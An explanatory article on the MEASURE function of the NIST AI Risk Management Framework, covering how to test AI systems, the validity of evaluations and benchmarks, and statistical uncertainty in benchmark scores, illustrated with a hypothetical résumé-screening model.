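# The MEASURE function of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and the validity of AI evaluations

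## What the MEASURE function asks organizations to do

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the measurement agency of the US Department of Commerce. It calibrates instruments, sells reference materials and writes technical guidance, but it is not a regulator. In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed NIST to create a resource to help organizations manage AI risks and develop and use AI responsibly. NIST responded with the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary framework of about forty pages.

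Drafting the framework took 18 months. It began with a request for information in July 2021 and went through a concept paper and two public drafts (NIST, 2021). More than 240 organizations from industry, universities, civil society and government contributed, according to *AI Risk Management Framework*, the introductory page at NIST's online resource center. The framework has to suit all these parties, in every sector and for every use of AI, so it is general. NIST sets no pass marks, does not prescribe a risk tolerance (the amount of risk an organization is ready to bear), and leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgment. Organizations may also use only the items that suit their needs and resources.

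### Four functions and seven characteristics

The framework's core has four functions. GOVERN covers the organization's policies, lines of responsibility, and leaders' attitude to risk. MAP covers one AI system and its surroundings, including what the system is for, who will use it, whom it could hurt, and how likely and serious the harm would be. The organization tests and monitors the system in MEASURE for the risks it found in MAP, and decides what to do about the results in MANAGE.

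NIST expects most users to set up GOVERN, continue to MAP, where they first decide whether to build or deploy the system, and then move back and forth among the functions. Risk tolerance shows how the functions connect. An organization sets up procedures to match its risk management effort to its risk tolerance (GOVERN 1.3), documents that tolerance (MAP 1.5), shows that the system's remaining safety risk does not exceed it (MEASURE 2.6), and decides whether to proceed (MANAGE 1.1).

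In a hypothetical example, a retail company receives about 40,000 applications a year for call center jobs. It trains a model on five years of its recruiters' decisions. The model scores each résumé from 0 to 100, and recruiters see only applications that score 70 or more. In MAP, the company records the risk that past recruiters may have marked down people with employment gaps and that the model may have learned to do the same. It also records that most of its applicants with such gaps are women who left work to care for children. The company sets its risk tolerance by requiring that applicants with a gap of a year or more go forward at no less than four-fifths of the rate of all other applicants.

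The company now has to test for this. NIST's abbreviation for such work is TEVV, for test, evaluation, verification and validation: the activities by which people examine an AI system or its components against its requirements and intended use, and find and fix problems. Engineers verify a system by checking it against its specification, and validate it by checking that it serves the use they built it for. TEVV is not a single exam before launch. NIST spreads it over the system's whole life:

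- During design, the team checks its assumptions about the data, the measurements and the setting.
- During development, it validates the model.
- At deployment, it tests the whole system in place, including users' experience of it and its compliance with the law.
- In operation, it monitors the system, tracks incidents and recalibrates.

Ideally the people who verify and validate are not the people who test and evaluate.

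What they examine the system for is a list of seven trustworthiness characteristics, each with its own subcategory in MEASURE.

| Characteristic | Meaning in brief | Subcategory |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Fit for a specific intended use, and able to keep performing as required | 2.5 |
| Safe | Does not, under defined conditions, endanger life, health, property or the environment | 2.6 |
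| Secure and resilient | Resists unauthorized access and use; withstands unexpected events or degrades gracefully | 2.7 |
| Accountable and transparent | People who deal with the system can get information about it, and someone answers for its outcomes | 2.8 |
| Explainable and interpretable | People can learn how the system works and what its output means in context | 2.9 |
| Privacy-enhanced | Safeguards human autonomy, identity and dignity | 2.10 |
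| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Addresses equality and equity, including harmful bias and discrimination | 2.11 |

NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics of trustworthiness, and says that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". It also warns that the characteristics can conflict. For example, a technique that protects privacy may reduce accuracy when data are sparse.

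### Choosing what to measure

MEASURE has four categories and 22 subcategories. NIST words nearly all of them as completed outcomes, so an organization has to infer the task from the outcome.

The three subcategories of MEASURE 1 concern the choice of methods. Under 1.1, an organization selects ways to measure the risks it listed in MAP, "starting with the most significant AI risks", and documents any that it will not or cannot measure. Under 1.2, it regularly reassesses whether its metrics are still appropriate and its controls still work. Under 1.3, it brings in independent assessors or internal experts who did not build the system. It also consults domain experts, users and affected communities, but only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so the organization decides how much outside advice it needs.

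For teams that need more concrete guidance, NIST keeps an online companion, the Playbook, which is also voluntary. For each subcategory, its chapter on this function, NIST's *Measure*, provides background under the heading "About", suggested actions, questions for the organization to answer in its documentation, and references.

The entry for 1.1 expands two sentences of the framework into twelve suggested actions. Some are hardly narrower than the original, such as identifying tests that demonstrate whether the system is fit for purpose and works as claimed. Others would change what a team does. The team would define acceptable limits for performance and plan for when the system goes past them, record the metrics it considered but did not use, and compare the system's performance before and after deployment. The documentation questions cover similar ground, including how the organization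 will monitor accuracy once the system is in use and what adversarial and stress testing it has done. The references include an engineering standard for verification and validation and a 2022 paper by Ganguli and colleagues on red-teaming language models, in which testers try to provoke harmful output.

In the twelfth action, NIST suggests that the organization document the risks from MAP that it will not measure, and justify the omission. An organization can therefore leave a risk unmeasured and still follow 1.1, provided it records this and gives a reason. This is sensible because some risks have no good metric, and a bad number can be worse than none. NIST also cautions that failure to measure a risk does not make the risk either high or low. But neither the framework nor the Playbook entry sets a standard for the justification, so the lack of a method and the lack of a budget would both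 satisfy the wording.

The retail company has a good reason to use the clause. For its main risk, it chooses a simple metric: the rate at which the model forwards applicants with an employment gap, divided by the rate for applicants without one. It also wants to know whether the model rejects people who would have done the job well. It can't measure this directly because it never sees the work of people it doesn't hire, so it lists this as an unmeasured risk and records the reason.

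### Testing the system

MEASURE 2 is the largest category, with 13 subcategories. The first four cover testing and monitoring. The organization documents its test sets, metrics and tools (2.1). When an evaluation involves people, the organization follows the applicable rules for protecting them and makes sure they represent the relevant population (2.2). It demonstrates the system's performance under conditions similar to deployment (2.3) and monitors the system in production (2.4).

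NIST acknowledges that data that represent everything a system will encounter in operation are often difficult and sometimes impossible to collect. It suggests, among other things, breaking results down by race, age, gender, ethnicity, ability or region, and studying how the actual users differ from the intended ones.

The seven subcategories in the table above come next. An organization has to demonstrate that its system is valid, reliable and safe, but it only has to evaluate or examine the other characteristics. Under 2.5, it also has to record how far its results generalize beyond the conditions in which it developed the technology. Subcategory 2.6, on safety, is the most detailed. The organization has to keep the remaining risk within its tolerance and show that the system can fail safely, particularly when someone operates it beyond the limits of its knowledge. Its safety metrics have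 to cover real-time monitoring and the speed of response to failures. Subcategory 2.12, on the environmental impact and sustainability of training and managing models, does not correspond to any of the seven characteristics.

Throughout the MEASURE function, NIST calls for rigorous software testing, comparison with performance benchmarks, formal reports and measures of uncertainty. It says independent review can reduce internal bias and conflicts of interest.

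A team from the retail company's audit department runs the test. It draws 2,000 résumés from last year's applications, 400 with an employment gap of a year or more and 1,600 without. The model forwards 480 of the 1,600 résumés without a gap (30 percent) and 72 of the 400 with one (18 percent). The ratio of the second rate to the first is 0.6, well below the company's minimum of 0.8.

The overall forwarding rate of 27.6 percent would not have revealed the problem. In its entry on 1.3, NIST says more generally that classical measures average across test cases, and that measurements focused on clusters of serious failures can make risk management more reliable.

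### Tracking risks and checking the measurements

Test results become outdated when applicants change, the company opens a new kind of job, or someone updates the software that reads the résumés. MEASURE 3 therefore covers tracking risks over time. Under 3.1, the organization has the people, methods and documentation to track known risks and identify new ones, partly by comparing the system's intended and actual performance. Under 3.2, it considers ways to track risks that current techniques cannot easily assess. This complements the exception in 1.1, because an organization can still monitor a risk that has no metric. Under 3.3, end users and affected communities can report problems and appeal the system's outcomes, and the organization builds their feedback into its evaluation metrics.

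The retail company lets rejected applicants ask for a human recruiter to read their résumé, and it counts how often the recruiter disagrees with the model. These appeals are a poor sample because the people who appeal are not typical of all rejected applicants. But they give the company some evidence about the good candidates it is losing, which is the risk it had listed as unmeasured.

The remaining subcategories are about the measurements more than the system. Under 2.13 the organization evaluates whether its TEVV metrics and processes are effective. MEASURE 4 brings other people into that judgment:

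- Domain experts and end users help connect the measurement approach to the setting in which the system will run (4.1).
- Experts and other people involved with the system help interpret the results, to confirm that it performs consistently as intended (4.2).
- The organization identifies improvements and declines in performance from consultations, including with affected communities, and from field data (4.3).

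These items overlap considerably with each other and with 1.2, and an organization could reasonably cover them all in one recurring review, as long as it actually does the review. Suppose a recruiter reads through the 400 résumés and notices that the software has counted full-time study as a gap in employment. The audit team would then have been comparing the wrong groups, and repeating its calculation would not have revealed the mistake.

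### From a result to a decision

The MANAGE function covers how the company responds to the ratio of 0.6. Under MANAGE 1.1, the company determines whether the model achieves its purpose and whether deployment should go ahead. NIST's possible responses to a high-priority risk are to mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept it. The company should also consider alternatives that do not use AI (MANAGE 2.1), which here means going back to having recruiters read everything.

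The company chooses to mitigate the risk by removing employment dates from the model's input text and retraining the model. It then repeats the test on the same 2,000 résumés. The model again forwards 480 of the 1,600 applicants without a gap, but now forwards 102 of the 400 with one, or 25.5 percent. The ratio rises to 0.85, which is above the limit. The company deploys the model, documents the remaining difference as a residual risk (MANAGE 1.4) and makes a named manager responsible for switching the model off if it stops working as intended (MANAGE 2.4).

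The company chose both the metric and the limit of 0.8. Following the framework gave it a record linking its decision to a test result, and that result to a risk someone had written down in advance. NIST similarly says that when trustworthiness characteristics conflict, measurement provides "a traceable basis to inform management decisions". The record does not establish whether the company should trust the test result.

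### The revision under way

NIST released version 1.0 of the framework on January 26, 2023, and has added to it since. NIST's main page on the subject, *AI Risk Management Framework*, lists a July 2024 profile for generative AI and an April 2026 concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure. A profile adapts the framework to a particular setting or technology.

A notice on the same page says that NIST is revising version 1.0. The reason is at least partly political. According to NIST's note above the web version of its *Executive Summary* (2023), the White House AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025 gave the agency the task of removing the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST had planned a review with formal input from the AI community by 2028. It does not appear to have published a revised text as of early December 2026,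 and it will update the Playbook only after the framework. A presidential order of September 29, 2026 told agencies to write "super intelligence" for "AI" but did not require them to rewrite older documents, as Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?*. NIST now uses "SI" in drafts such as *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), issued in a new series numbered SP 2400.

The note lists topics rather than subcategories, so what will change can only be inferred. The clearest target is GOVERN 3, which is outside MEASURE and covers workforce "diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility", nearly the same words the White House wants removed. Within MEASURE, the instruction could affect 2.11, on fairness and bias, because NIST explains fairness partly in terms of equity, and 2.12, on environmental impact. But neither subcategory uses the terms on the White House's list,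 and none of the 22 mentions misinformation. A literal edit would therefore leave both unchanged, while a broader one might remove 2.12 and reword 2.11, the subcategory under which the retail company tested its model.

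## What "valid" means in the framework, and how a test can measure the wrong thing

The retail company deployed its model because a ratio rose from 0.6 to 0.85. Whether that was a good reason depends on whether the test was valid. NIST uses "valid" in several ways. Usually it means that a system does what an organization requires of it. In a few places, mostly in the Playbook, it means that a test measures what its designers intended. Because these meanings differ, a company can use a test that measures the wrong thing and still show that its system meets every requirement.

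### A valid system and a valid measurement

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the part of the framework that explains the seven characteristics, takes its definition of validation for systems from ISO 9000, the international standard for quality management vocabulary. Validation means objective evidence that a system fulfills the requirements for a specific intended use. The same definition would apply to a pump or a payroll program. It does not cover whether the requirements themselves are good.

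NIST takes its definition of accuracy from another international standard, under which results are accurate if they are close to the true values "or the values accepted as being true". The definition allows accepted values because the true ones are often unavailable. The retail company doesn't know which past applicants would have been good at the job, so it accepts its recruiters' decisions as the true values. If it requires the model to agree with the recruiters on at least 90 percent of résumés that were not in the training data, a model that agrees on 93 percent meets the requirement, even though nobody has checked whether the recruiters were right.

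That is a question about the measurement. In the Playbook entry for MEASURE 2.5, NIST warns about proxies, which are stand-ins that development teams construct for things they cannot observe or measure directly. Its examples are fairness, honesty, the propensity to commit a crime and, conveniently for the retail company, "hireability". It suggests that organizations find ways to measure three forms of validity:

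- Construct validity: the test measures the concept it is supposed to measure.
- Internal validity: other factors do not influence the relationship under test.
- External validity: the results generalize beyond the training conditions.

The company's audit raises all three issues. If the company thinks fairness means equal chances for equally capable applicants, the ratio of forwarding rates has limited construct validity because it doesn't account for capability.

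Internal validity is a problem for the original result of 0.6. Applicants with gaps may also have less experience, so the result alone does not show that the model penalized the gaps. The retest is better evidence because it used the same résumés, and the ratio rose once the model could no longer see employment dates. External validity is uncertain because the résumés came from last year's applicants for call center jobs, and the ratio could be quite different for warehouse jobs.

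The framework itself, NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, contains little of this. "Construct validation" appears once, undefined, at the end of a list of things to identify and document under MAP 2.3. External validity also appears once, in the passage on accuracy. An organization that reads the framework but not the Playbook could easily miss the subject.

In the Playbook's entry for MEASURE 2.3, NIST adds some confusion by giving false positive and false negative rates as examples of validity. A team calculates these error rates against whatever values it has accepted as true. The retail company's model could therefore have very low error rates because it copies the recruiters' mistakes.

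### From a construct to a number

The Playbook entry cites *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) for the idea that a proxy needs its own validation. Jacobs and Wallach brought this idea from the social sciences into the study of algorithms. Psychologists and political scientists have long had to measure constructs that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or ideology. They infer a construct from things they can observe, called indicators. A measurement model is the set of assumptions, usually statistical, that links the indicators to the construct.

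Jacobs and Wallach begin with height, which is about as easy as measurement gets. Each reading from a ruler equals the person's true height plus an error:

reading = h + e

If the errors are random and average zero, the mean of many readings approaches h. But suppose the readings are heights that people report on dating sites. Men and women both exaggerate, men more than women, so the errors don't average zero and collecting more profiles won't help.

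Socioeconomic status is harder to measure because no instrument measures it directly. A researcher who uses income as the indicator assumes that status and income are the same, and so underestimates the status of an artist with a large fortune and a small income.

The same notation works for the résumé model. Let q be how well an applicant would do the job, and let g be 1 for an applicant with an employment gap and 0 for anyone else. If recruiters mark down gaps by an amount b, their assessment is:

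assessment = q − b × g + e

Over five years of decisions, the random errors largely cancel out but b remains, so a model that predicts the assessments perfectly has also learned b. Removing employment dates from the input made this penalty harder to learn, but it did not address any other habits the recruiters may have, and the model still predicts their assessments rather than q.

Some US health care providers use models to choose patients for programs that give extra help to people with complex illnesses. The programs are for patients with the greatest care needs, but many of the models predict the cost of care instead. Jacobs and Wallach discuss an analysis by Obermeyer and colleagues of one such model, in which only 18 percent of the patients selected for extra help were Black. Black patients had much lower past costs than white patients with comparable needs, partly because they had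 less access to care. Computer scientists mostly rely on testing a model on new data. Such a test could show that the model predicted new patients' costs very well, but it would not have revealed that costs understated Black patients' needs.

Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects. The retail company could turn each into a question about the model's scores.

| Aspect | Question for the retail company |
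|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the scores look plausible to people who know the job? |
| Content validity | Do recruiters' decisions reflect everything that makes someone good at the job, and nothing else? |
| Convergent validity | Do the scores agree with an established measure, such as a validated work test? |
| Discriminant validity | Do the scores track something they shouldn't, such as time spent caring for children? |
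| Predictive validity | Do hires with higher scores resolve more customers' problems? |
| Hypothesis validity | Do the scores fit what researchers expect, for example that relevant experience helps? |
| Consequential validity | What happens to applicants and to the workforce when the company uses the scores? |

None of these checks establishes validity alone. The company can check predictive validity only for people it hired, which leaves out the rejected applicants it is most worried about. Convergent validity can mislead if the other measure has the same flaw. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Several such products use arrests as a proxy for crimes, so their scores would probably agree, but that agreement would provide no evidence about crimes that never led to an arrest.

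The ISO definition can cover this case if the requirement is written carefully. If the company had written its requirement as "forwards the people who would do the job well", it could not have validated the model by comparing it with the recruiters. But the company would then need some way to tell who would do the job well, so it would again have to choose an indicator and defend it.

According to Burstein and LaFlair (2024), in *Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet*, specialists in educational testing generally agree that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted and used, not of the test itself. Anyone who uses a score assumes at least that the scoring was appropriate and unbiased, that repeating the test would give a similar score, and that performance on the test carries over to the real task. Each assumption depends on the one before it, so good evidence that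 performance carries over cannot make up for biased scoring.

The amount of evidence needed therefore depends on the claim. In *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), a validity framework for AI evaluation, an evaluator first decides whether a claim concerns a criterion or a construct. "The model forwards the résumés our recruiters would have forwarded" concerns a criterion, and the company can check it directly. "The model finds the best applicants" concerns a construct, and 93 percent agreement with the recruiters is weak evidence for it.

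### How common the problem is

Most evidence on this comes from benchmarks for language models. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method that developers use to compare models. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how researchers build benchmarks. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, a language model screened those down to 522, and human reviewers kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. Twenty-nine experts then answered 21 questions about each article's benchmark, covering the concept, the tasks, the scoring and the article's claims.

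Nearly every article had a weakness somewhere. The main results were:

- 78.2 percent defined the concept they set out to measure, but 47.8 percent of those definitions were contested.
- Fewer than 10 percent used complete real-world tasks.
- 12.3 percent took all their test items from data that happened to be easy to get, and another 27 percent took some that way.
- 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.
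- 53.4 percent offered any evidence of construct validity.

These figures describe what authors wrote, and a benchmark can be sound even if its authors never defended it. The coding was also somewhat subjective. For the 46 articles that two reviewers read, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without publishing at a conference, some of which are influential. Still, if almost half of authors give no reason to think that their benchmark measures what they say it does, a company that relies on the benchmark's name is taking a risk.

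GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school math problems, is one of the better cases. Bean and colleagues consider it generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school math, but are more doubtful when people treat the score as a measure of logical reasoning. They also note that models did noticeably worse on a new set of similar problems. The likely cause is contamination, where a score partly measures memory because the test questions, or something close to them, were in the models' training data.

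Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks. They excluded eight benchmarks, four because the models' scores were too close together and four because of formatting problems. They labeled each benchmark with the concept it was meant to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge or bias, and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. Two reasoning tests should produce similar rankings, and a reasoning test should agree less with a knowledge test.

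Benchmarks for the same concept often didn't produce similar rankings. Rankings on reasoning benchmarks matched those on knowledge benchmarks about as well as they matched one another. Among benchmarks for bias, for refusing harmful requests and for detecting unsafe content, rankings that should have agreed were frequently unrelated or even reversed. In an analysis of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did.

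MEASURE 2.11 covers fairness and bias, but BBQ, a benchmark for bias, may measure reasoning ability more than bias. One BBQ question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might choose John because it associates men with strength or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that developers report for new commercial models. A company that switches to a model with better reasoning could therefore see its bias score improve mainly because of the better reasoning.

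There are other explanations for some of these patterns. Bias may be several different things, so two good tests of it could disagree. A general ability that helps models with every kind of task could also make reasoning and knowledge look alike, and Desai and colleagues did not adjust for this. Their method can also confirm that a distinction is real. Benchmarks for refusing harmful requests and for refusing harmless ones ranked the models in nearly opposite orders, as we would expect if some models are more cautious than others.

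### What NIST has added

NIST first dealt with misleading tests of language models in its generative AI profile (AI 600-1), published in July 2024. It cautioned that anecdotal tests with video games, or with exams written for people, do not guarantee that a system is valid or reliable in the field concerned. A licensing exam works for people partly because someone who can pass it usually has other skills it doesn't test, which nobody can assume of a language model. Bean and colleagues point out that AIME, a math competition popular as a benchmark, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A high score is therefore poor evidence that a model can do arithmetic with large numbers.

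On January 30, 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, since renamed CAISSI) released more detailed guidance in AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark evaluations of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* acknowledges that consistent practices for making evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible "are only beginning to emerge". AI 800-2 has three parts, which follow an evaluation from its objective to the published claim.

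Suppose the retail company wants to replace its résumé model with a general-purpose language model, and a vendor reports a score of 91 percent on a public reading comprehension test.

1. The evaluator defines the objective and selects a benchmark. This step protects construct validity. The company wants to know whether the model can recognize a good call center worker, and a reading test covers only a small part of that.
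2. The evaluator implements and runs the test. This mostly concerns internal validity. If the model had internet access during the test, it could have looked up the answers, and the score would partly reflect its skill at searching.
3. The evaluator analyzes and reports the results. The vendor can fairly say that the model answered 91 percent of these questions correctly under stated settings. "Understands résumés" is a much larger claim, and it needs evidence of construct and external validity.

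According to ExecutiveGov, a government contracting news site, CAISI's recommendations cover external validity, contamination through internet access, uncertainty and the need to qualify claims. They should discourage the vendor from overstating its result, but they can't supply a good benchmark where none exists. The work of Desai and colleagues also suggests that an evaluator who selects a benchmark by its label may choose badly. NIST says that automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective, and presents them as particularly useful for organizations short of time, expertise or resources.

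Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), written by researchers who study the reliability of AI agents, also criticized the choice of objective, arguing that accuracy is not sufficient. The comment period closed on March 31. AI 800-2 was still a draft in July, when the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science linked to it, and NIST does not appear to have finalized it since.

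A broader draft, AI 200-2, followed in August. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presents it as a method for designing an assessment of any kind of AI system around an organization's own goals. The name plays on "decathlon" because a system goes through a set of events, each of which produces data on a concept the organization cares about. According to Corporate Compliance Insights' summary of the four stages, the organization states its objectives before it decides what to measure, and interprets the evidence at the end. This order helps with construct validity because it makes it harder to start from whichever metric is easiest to calculate. But the organization still has to show that an event produces evidence about the concept, which is the difficult part.

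Benchmarks test a model alone, but many risks and benefits depend on what people do with it. NIST's draft SP 2400-801, released on November 24, 2026 and open for comment until February 22, is about measuring uplift, which is how much AI increases what people can do. Measuring uplift requires a study with human participants, and in such studies internal and external validity have their traditional meanings from experimental science.

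In a simple uplift study, researchers might give 200 customer service trainees the same written complaints to resolve, assigning half at random to work with an AI assistant and half to work without one. Random assignment protects internal validity because it makes the groups similar, on average, in skill and motivation. If the trainees with the assistant resolve 70 percent of the complaints and the others resolve 55 percent, the assistant probably caused the 15-point difference. Other problems could still distort the comparison. Some trainees in the group without the assistant might use AI on their phones, which would make the uplift look too small, or the weakest trainees in one group might drop out.

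External validity depends on who took part, what they did and when. Experienced staff may gain less than trainees, live callers are harder to deal with than written complaints, and a newer assistant could change the result within months. Researchers often have to trade external validity for internal validity, because the controls that isolate the assistant's effect also make the task less like ordinary work. Construct validity is a separate problem. If the researchers count a complaint as resolved whenever the trainee closes it, even a perfectly randomized study will measure how fast people close complaints rather than how fast they resolve them.

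NIST launched another program, the AI Technology Evaluation, in July 2026 to address contamination. NIST provides exclusive data for grading models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the program will initially focus on models that process both images and text, and its test data are blind, meaning that models have no exposure to them in advance. Blind data protect internal validity by ruling out memorized answers as an explanation for a high score.

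Using blind data does not make a test's questions relevant to a particular company's use, and a secret test can measure the wrong concept as easily as a public one. Secrecy also makes such a mistake harder to find. Desai and colleagues could explain the odd results for BBQ because they could read its questions, but outside researchers cannot read the questions that NIST keeps secret.

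## Reliability and measurement uncertainty

A test can measure the right concept and still give a different result the next time someone runs it. A system that passed the test can also fail the following day. People call both problems a lack of reliability, but the first is in the measurement and the second is in the system.

In section 3.1 of the framework, NIST applies the term "reliability" to systems. It follows ISO/IEC TS 5723, an international vocabulary for trustworthiness, which defines reliability as an item's ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. A measurement, by contrast, is reliable if repeating it gives consistent results.

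The reliability of a measurement is separate from the reliability of the system being measured. Suppose the retail company's software can't read scanned résumés, which make up a third of the total. The company tests it on a new sample every week, and it reads about 67 percent each time, so the measurement is reliable even though the system isn't. The company then fixes the software so that it reads every résumé correctly, but a different temporary worker marks the results each week from vague instructions. One passes 95 percent of the résumés and the next passes 70 percent, so the measurement is now the unreliable part.

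### An interval needs a quantity

In section 5.3 of the framework, NIST asks for performance testing "with associated measures of uncertainty". In the Playbook entry for MEASURE 2.5, NIST suggests that organizations assess "system variance" and lists confidence intervals, standard deviations, standard errors, bootstrapping and cross-validation as standard approaches.

A standard deviation describes how widely individual results spread, while a standard error describes how far an average is likely to be from the true value. A 95 percent confidence interval usually extends about two standard errors on either side of the average. In bootstrapping, an analyst redraws many samples from the existing results and recalculates the average each time. In cross-validation, a team trains the model several times, each time holding out a different part of the data for testing, so the spread of results also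 reflects changes in the training data. Neither the framework nor the Playbook specifies which quantity the confidence interval should describe.

This matters for the retail company, which deployed its model because a ratio of 0.85 was above its limit of 0.8. If the company only wants to know about the 2,000 résumés in the test, and the model always gives the same résumé the same score, the ratio is exactly 0.85. If it wants to know about future applicants, the test résumés are a sample, and a standard 95 percent interval for the ratio runs from 0.71 to 1.02, with the limit well inside it. The interval for the old model's ratio of 0.6 runs from 0.48 to 0.75, so the company had good evidence that the old model failed but not that the new one passed. At the same forwarding rates, it would need to test a little over 18,000 résumés to put the new model's whole interval above 0.8.

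NIST is stricter about its own laboratory results. *Guidelines for Evaluating and Expressing the Uncertainty of NIST Measurement Results* (Taylor and Kuyatt, 1994) starts from the measurand, the specific quantity being measured, and treats a result as complete only when it comes with a quantitative statement of uncertainty. NIST's policy also calls for a list of every component of that uncertainty and a detailed description of how the laboratory evaluated each one.

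### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

In February 2026, CAISI and NIST's Information Technology Laboratory published AI 800-3, a report on the statistics of benchmarks. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguish two quantities that evaluators often run together:

- Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the fixed set of questions in the benchmark.
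- Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all the questions similar to those in the benchmark.

A company choosing a model usually cares about generalized accuracy, since its staff will never ask the exact questions in the benchmark. Estimates of benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy are often nearly the same, but their uncertainties can be very different.

A score varies for two reasons. Some questions are harder than others, and a model may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives how these combine when an evaluator draws n questions at random and asks each one K times:

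variance of the estimate = B / n + W / (nK)

B is the between-question variance, which is how much the model's chance of success varies from question to question. W is the mean within-question variance, which is how much its answers to the same question vary between attempts. The formula is for generalized accuracy. For benchmark accuracy, the questions are fixed, so only the W term remains.

Suppose an evaluator asks a model 50 questions, 20 times each, and the model always gets the same 25 right and the other 25 wrong. Its score is 50 percent. W is 0 because the model never changes its answer, and B is 0.25, the variance of a set that is half ones and half zeros. The half-width of a 95 percent interval for the score is 1.96 times the square root of the score's variance.

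| Calculation | Variance | 95% half-width |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | 0 / 1,000 = 0 | 0 points |
| Generalized accuracy | 0.25 / 50 + 0 / 1,000 = 0.005 | about 14 points |
| All 1,000 answers wrongly treated as independent | 0.25 / 1,000 = 0.00025 | about 3 points |

The evaluator can be certain of the score on these 50 questions, but the score on similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 64 percent. The 3-point figure is wrong for both quantities because it counts 20 identical answers to a question as 20 separate pieces of evidence, when the last 19 added no information. If the evaluator had spent the same 1,000 attempts on 1,000 different questions, and the model had got half of them right, 3 points would have been correct for generalized accuracy.

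The opposite mistake is also common. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, describes a simple method, which divides the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions. In this example, this method gives about 14 points, which is valid for generalized accuracy but far too wide for benchmark accuracy.

Repeating questions helps when a model's answers vary. In Miller's example, the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Asking each question twice instead of once cuts the variance by a third, and asking six times cuts it by five-ninths. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds, so reducing it further requires more questions.

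Some evaluators try to remove the variation by setting the model's temperature, which controls the randomness in its choice of words, to zero. Miller advises against this unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that setting. In a true-or-false version of the same case, a temperature of zero makes the model either always right or always wrong on each question, which triples the between-question variance.

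The formula also assumes that the evaluator drew the questions independently. DROP, a reading comprehension benchmark, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions wrong at once. When Miller allowed for this in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error was about three times as large.

### The mixed model

So far the calculations have needed only averages and variances. Keller and colleagues also demonstrate a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), a technique that is common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. A GLMM estimates the ability of each language model and the difficulty of each question together. For right-or-wrong answers, a standard form is:

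ln( p<sub>ij</sub> / (1 − p<sub>ij</sub>) ) = α + β<sub>i</sub> + r<sub>j</sub>, where r<sub>j</sub> ~ N(0, σ²)

- p<sub>ij</sub> is the probability that language model i answers question j correctly. The left side of the equation is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, which can take any value, while a probability has to stay between 0 and 1.
- α is the baseline for all the language models and questions.
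- β<sub>i</sub> is how much better or worse language model i is than that baseline. Statisticians call this a fixed effect because they want to know about these particular models.
- r<sub>j</sub> is how much easier or harder question j is. This is a random effect, which means that the analyst treats the questions as a sample from a larger population.
- σ² is the variance of r<sub>j</sub> in that population, and N means a normal distribution, or bell curve.

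Researchers adapt the terms to their data. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026), on environmental reporting in AI research, uses a similar equation for language models that answered yes-or-no questions about 200 papers, and treats the paper as the random effect. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026), a re-evaluation of a math benchmark, uses the template behind each group of questions, because variants of one template are not independent. In AI 800-3, the random effect is the question's difficulty.

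Suppose α + β<sub>i</sub> is 1 for some language model and σ is 2. The model has a 73 percent chance of correctly answering a question of average difficulty, where r<sub>j</sub> is 0. Its chance is 95 percent if the question is two units easier and 27 percent if it is two units harder. Generalized accuracy is the average chance over the whole bell curve of question difficulty, about 65 percent. It is below 73 percent because the model's chance falls more on hard questions than it rises on easy ones.

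This extra structure can make the intervals narrower, but the analyst has to assume more:

- The questions in the benchmark are like a random draw from the population of interest.
- Their difficulties follow a bell curve on the log-odds scale.
- Once the difficulty of a question is known, repeated answers to it are independent.
- In this simple form, a hard question is harder for every language model by the same amount.

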